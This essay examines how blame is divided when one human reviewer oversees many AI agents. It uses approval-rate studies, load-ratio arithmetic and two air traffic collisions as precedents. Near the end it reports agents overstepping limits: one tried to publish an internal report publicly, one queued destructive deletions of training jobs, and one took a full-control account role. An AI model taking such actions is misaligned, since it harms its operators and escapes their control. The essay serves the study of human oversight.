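In the experiments on AI oversight, each overseer dealt with a single AI, but companies now run many AI agents at once. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running commands, editing files and using other software. The experiments don't show how people would judge a reviewer who missed one agent's mistake because she had hundreds to watch, so any answer has to come from analogies, single cases and arithmetic.

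### The work in late 2026

Reviewers approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting files, and examine its finished work, such as a change to a program.

In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. That total doesn't show how many agents each person is responsible for. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to.

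Finished work is already piling up for human reviewers. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and a study of one company's "2x mandate" is titled *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Programmers don't agree on whose fault this is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists among its sources articles titled "AI Wrote the Code. Now Nobody Can Review It" and "AI Didn't Kill Code Review – You Did".

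The best figures on approvals come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but they may reject a plan because it is unsatisfactory rather than dangerous.

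In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Unless the researchers chose the moment of the swap at random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may just have been the ones who clicked fastest. The study directly tested what reviewers catch, but it did not measure blame, and each tester followed one session rather than many agents.

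### Two hundred agents, one reviewer

Take an invented reviewer who is responsible for 200 agents. Each agent makes six requests an hour, and a proper check takes 20 seconds.

load ratio = (200 × 6 × 20) / 3,600 = 24,000 / 3,600 = 6.67

If she works perfectly, she can check 180 of the 1,200 requests that arrive each hour, or 15%. If one request is dangerous and looks like the rest, she will miss it 85% of the time. A reviewer who wasted a third of every hour would check 10% and miss it 90% of the time, so the load would still account for almost all of the risk.

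| Agents | Checking needed per hour | Load ratio | Most that one reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,800 seconds | 0.5 | 100% |
| 30 | 3,600 seconds | 1 | 100% |
| 60 | 7,200 seconds | 2 | 50% |
| 200 | 24,000 seconds | 6.67 | 15% |

She could instead spend three seconds on each request. After an accident, a record of three-second approvals would make her look hasty, as the keystroke record did for the Florida radiologist.

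Her employer's setup determines what happens to the other 1,020 requests. If agents go ahead unless she stops them, most of their actions happen without her seeing them, and her failure is an omission. If agents must wait for her approval, every action is checked, but the fleet does only 15% of the work it could do, so her employer has a strong reason to press her to approve faster. If she then approves the dangerous request, the log will record her approval. Observers may find that harder to excuse than a request she never opened, even though the load ratio was the same. Requiring her approval looks safer, but it could therefore make her a moral crumple zone.

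Many employers would sort the requests by risk first. Suppose software marks 120 of the 1,200 as risky. Checking those takes 2,400 seconds, which leaves her time for 60 others. If the dangerous request was one of the 120, she had time to check it, and observers will ask why she didn't. The total of 1,200 hardly excuses her.

She could have checked fewer than 6% of the 1,080 unmarked requests. If the dangerous request was among them, she has a very good excuse, and observers have more reason to question whoever built the sorting software or decided how many requests it should mark.

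Sorting can also hide an impossible load. Risky requests are often the hard ones, and if each takes two minutes to check properly, the 120 marked requests need four hours of work. Their load ratio alone is then 4, and even a perfect reviewer could check only 30 of them in the hour. Someone who learns that the reviewer missed a request marked "high risk" won't necessarily learn that 119 others had the same mark that hour. The mark makes avoiding the miss look as easy as the nurse's ten-minute check on the sixth bed.

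### One controller over Überlingen

Air traffic control is the closest human precedent, because one controller watches many aircraft, which move independently and each need only brief attention. Two collisions show how investigators, courts and the press have divided the blame, though two cases can't establish a general pattern.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died, most of them children. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich, where Peter Nielsen was working alone while a colleague took a break.

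The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructed Nielsen's workload. He was covering two adjacent workstations and two radio frequencies. Maintenance had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. The telephone system had failed too. He spent time trying to phone another airport about a delayed flight, while German controllers who had seen the danger tried eleven times to call him. When he noticed the conflict, he told the Russian crew to descend. He didn't know that the cargo jet's collision-avoidance system had also instructed its crew to descend.

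The BFU named the controller's late instruction as an immediate cause and Skyguide's practice of leaving one controller in charge when traffic was light as a systemic cause. Managers had known about this practice for years. But the BFU concluded that he could generally have handled the three aircraft safely, so by its assessment the workload was not structurally impossible. He ran out of time because his tools failed and nobody had planned for how one person would cope with that.

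Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the BFU's report. In 2004, Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* described the cause as primarily human error. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the controller was to blame and that he was overworked. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* called Skyguide the most widely criticised party. In 2007, Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* said the same report mostly blamed Skyguide's negligence. Knowing that the controller was overloaded evidently did not determine whom journalists presented as most to blame.

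In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed Nielsen, the controller, at Nielsen's home. Eight other Skyguide employees went on trial in 2007, and several blamed Nielsen. The court convicted three managers and the leader of the maintenance project of negligent homicide, and gave the managers suspended one-year sentences. The judge said that having only one controller for the whole centre at night "goes completely against air traffic security principles," according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). He also told the defendants that they could not excuse themselves by arguing that someone else could have prevented the disaster.

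Nielsen was not on trial, so the Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* goes too far in concluding that the ruling cleared his name. The verdict is good evidence that a court will convict people who tolerate understaffing, but it doesn't show that the court excused the person who worked the shift. The court also convicted individual managers rather than the company, though unlike the new school principal in Japan, these managers had taken part in what went wrong.

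In 2006, a civil court in Constance held yet another party, the German state, responsible because Germany had never validly transferred the task of securing that airspace to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006).

### Twelve aircraft over the Potomac

The Washington controller in January 2025 had far more traffic than Nielsen. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for seven airplanes and five helicopters, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Investigator describes intense air traffic at time of deadly midair collision*. If the positions had been separate, he would have had only the seven airplanes.

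The final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains why nobody relieved him. The supervisor, who decided whether to split the positions, told investigators there had been no need because they had only one helicopter at a time. He had been supervising for over two hours, and the NTSB concluded that this had probably made him less alert. Controllers should have a break after two hours, but no such rule covered supervisors. The tower also had no guidance on when a controller with too much traffic should ask for help.

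The tower had kept the positions combined for more than five hours before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Presentation* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the supervisor had also allowed arriving flights to follow each other more closely, which made it harder to fit departures between them. Above the supervisor, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not acted even though air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns about collisions.

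The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* presents the workload finding as a criticism of the system, not of any individual controller. That is true of this finding but too generous as a summary, because the NTSB also criticized what the controller and his assistant did in the last two minutes. The NTSB partly excused the controller and named the FAA first, which resembles a transfer of blame. But its task is to find causes, and its conclusions don't show how the public divided the blame.

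The table shows which of the six workload cues each collision offered, using facts from the BFU and the NTSB.

| Cue | Überlingen | Potomac |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted limit on the load | Rules for working alone existed, but only for daytime | A two-hour limit between breaks, but no guidance on traffic |
| Who set the load | Managers accepted one controller at night | The supervisor kept the positions combined |
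| Others failed too | Colleagues had worked alone at night for years | The assistant and the supervisor also failed to act on the developing conflict |
| Ignored warnings | Regulators had questioned daytime solo work after two near misses | Air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns |
| Savings motive | Unclear: a newly privatized company was short of controllers | Unclear: the system favoured efficient traffic flow |
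| Could refuse or object | Could call his colleague back from a break | Could ask for the positions to be split |

In both cases the controller could have asked for help but decided he could manage. The BFU thinks a controller working at night would have had to overcome a psychological barrier to interrupt a colleague's rest. A formal right to ask for help does little for an overseer who judges, often correctly, that the busy period will soon pass.

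### The six cues for an AI reviewer

There seems to be no accepted number of agents per reviewer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to track whether human oversight keeps up as AI takes over more AI research, since existing data may not show it. Until there is a norm, each side can choose its own comparison. The reviewer's lawyer could cite the engineer with three or four sessions to make 200 agents look absurd, while her employer could cite the platform with 30,000 to make 200 look modest. An employer could calculate its own limit (30 agents in the invented example), but only if it measured how long a proper check takes. A limit on agents alone would also fail if each agent began to make twice as many requests.

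It is often unclear who set the reviewer's workload. The hospital assigned the nurse her patients, but an engineer may open all of her agent sessions herself. Users also loosen their own controls. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Someone who knows only this could conclude that the reviewer chose not to check the agent's work.

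But her employer may have left her little choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites a 2025 CNBC report that Shopify's chief executive wanted staff to prove AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more people. Under that rule, a reviewer who needed a second reviewer would first have to show that AI couldn't do the work. As with the radiologist paid per scan, observers need to know what would have happened to her if she had worked more slowly.

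The evidence that others also fail is better for AI reviewers than for nurses, because the researchers gave 1,053 testers the same kind of test and counted the misses that did no harm. Of those testers, 910 approved a dangerous command. An investigator who asks whether a colleague would have made the same mistake could cite that figure in the reviewer's favour.

But in the same study, the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. In the Brown University experiments, jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a problem that an AI had found. They might also judge a reviewer more harshly if software would have stopped a command she approved. That comparison should also count against her employer if it could have used the software and didn't.

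Warnings should be easy to find. A screen that shows 1,020 unchecked requests every hour is a warning, even if no tired employee writes a memo. Since August 2026, employers have also had Anthropic's published figures on how rarely people catch dangerous commands. A manager could dismiss those figures because they came from someone else's testers, just as a hospital manager can dismiss general research on staffing, but it would be much harder to dismiss the company's own queue.

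A savings motive is also easy to find, because companies use agents to get more work from each person. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes one future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Observers who dislike that aim can prove it without a secret document. But some observers will see it as ordinary business, because getting more done is not the same as cutting a position.

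The more important difference is that the company can reduce the workload even when it can't hire anyone. Skyguide was short of controllers when Europe as a whole lacked about 12% of those it needed. A hospital can't easily send patients home when two nurses are ill. A company with one reviewer and 200 agents can switch off 170 of them, and the load ratio falls to 1 at once. In the terms of Malle and colleagues, the company has the capacity to prevent the overload. The work would be late, but in many cases the delay would hurt nobody. This makes the case against the company stronger than the case against most hospitals, provided observers realize that it could have switched agents off.

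A reviewer has a weaker formal right to refuse than nurses in Texas, whose safe-harbor procedure doesn't cover her. But she may have more power in practice, because she might be able to pause the agents herself. If she could have paused them and didn't, observers may blame her, as they could blame the Washington controller for not asking for help. Whether she was free to pause them depends on how her employer treats people who slow the work down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites a 2025 Fortune report that Coinbase's chief executive had fired engineers who wouldn't use AI. An employee who has read that may not believe she is free to pause the agents.

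Together, these cues give observers good reasons to blame the employer. They excuse the reviewer less reliably, because observers could take a risk mark, a quick approval or an unused pause button as evidence that she had a choice.

### What nurses and controllers don't face

When an agent causes harm, observers can also blame the company that developed it. If the reviewer works for an AI developer, that company may also be her employer. Otherwise the two are separate, and each can blame the other or the reviewer. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because its automated check doesn't remove all risk. This advice is sensible, but after an accident an employer could cite it to argue that the reviewer should have checked the change.

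The developer also decides much of what a reviewer sees. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so most requests no longer reach a person. Companies can set a different default for their staff. If the check lets a dangerous command through, the reviewer has a strong excuse because she never saw it. Observers could then blame the developer that built the check, the employer that relied on it, or both. If they blame only the developer, the reviewer is excused but the blame does not transfer to her employer. An experiment would therefore need separate blame ratings for the reviewer, the employer and the developer.

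The second difference is that an agent system can log each request, how long the reviewer had it open and what she decided. A detailed record can still be unfair, as the Potomac investigation shows. Investigators could time the controller's transmissions to a tenth of a second, but they couldn't establish why the tower had combined the two positions that day. The tower had dropped its requirement to write down a reason in June 2024. As a result, the record covered the controller's conduct far more completely than the decision that set his workload.

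The NTSB now wants every tower to log when it combines another position with local control, and why. An employer could record how many agents each reviewer had, who approved that number, and how many requests were waiting. Without those entries, a log of the reviewer's work would mostly show her clicks.

The workload of someone reviewing agents can also grow much faster than workloads in a hospital ward or at an airport. Runways limit how many aircraft can land, and Washington's airport was handling 36 arrivals an hour, but a company can start another hundred agents in an evening. At Nuro, which Anthropic describes as a customer, research agents run overnight and return finished code for review by morning.

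A few agents are enough to cause this problem if their tasks are long. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that one Claude model could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR counts the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose ten agents each finish a 16-hour task overnight, and a reviewer needs a tenth of that time, or 96 minutes, to check each one:

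load ratio = (10 × 96) / 480 = 2

The reviewer's load doubled last night, so she starts her eight-hour day with two days of work. If she had agreed to review five such tasks a day, her agreement would not cover the other five. But an observer who knows that she coped for months may take her record as proof that she could have coped again. Long experience with a nurse's usual workload helps people judge the nurse fairly, but experience with the reviewer's usual workload is out of date now that it has doubled.

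### Who is named when an agent goes wrong

Anthropic describes three incidents in 2026 in which its automated check stopped one of its own agents. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A third, which had to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the account. Anthropic mentions Claude and the automated check, but no human reviewer.

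These are weak evidence about blame, because nobody came to harm and the company was promoting the check. Cases in which a person approved the action are more worrying. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged as possibly harmful. Among those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A model graded the sessions, and people may use manual approval for different kinds of work, so the check alone may not explain the gap.

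In such a session, outsiders would know which company made the agent, while the employer would know who clicked "approve". The public might therefore blame the agent's maker for an incident while the employer privately disciplined the reviewer. Anyone who judged accountability only by the names in news reports would overlook the reviewer.
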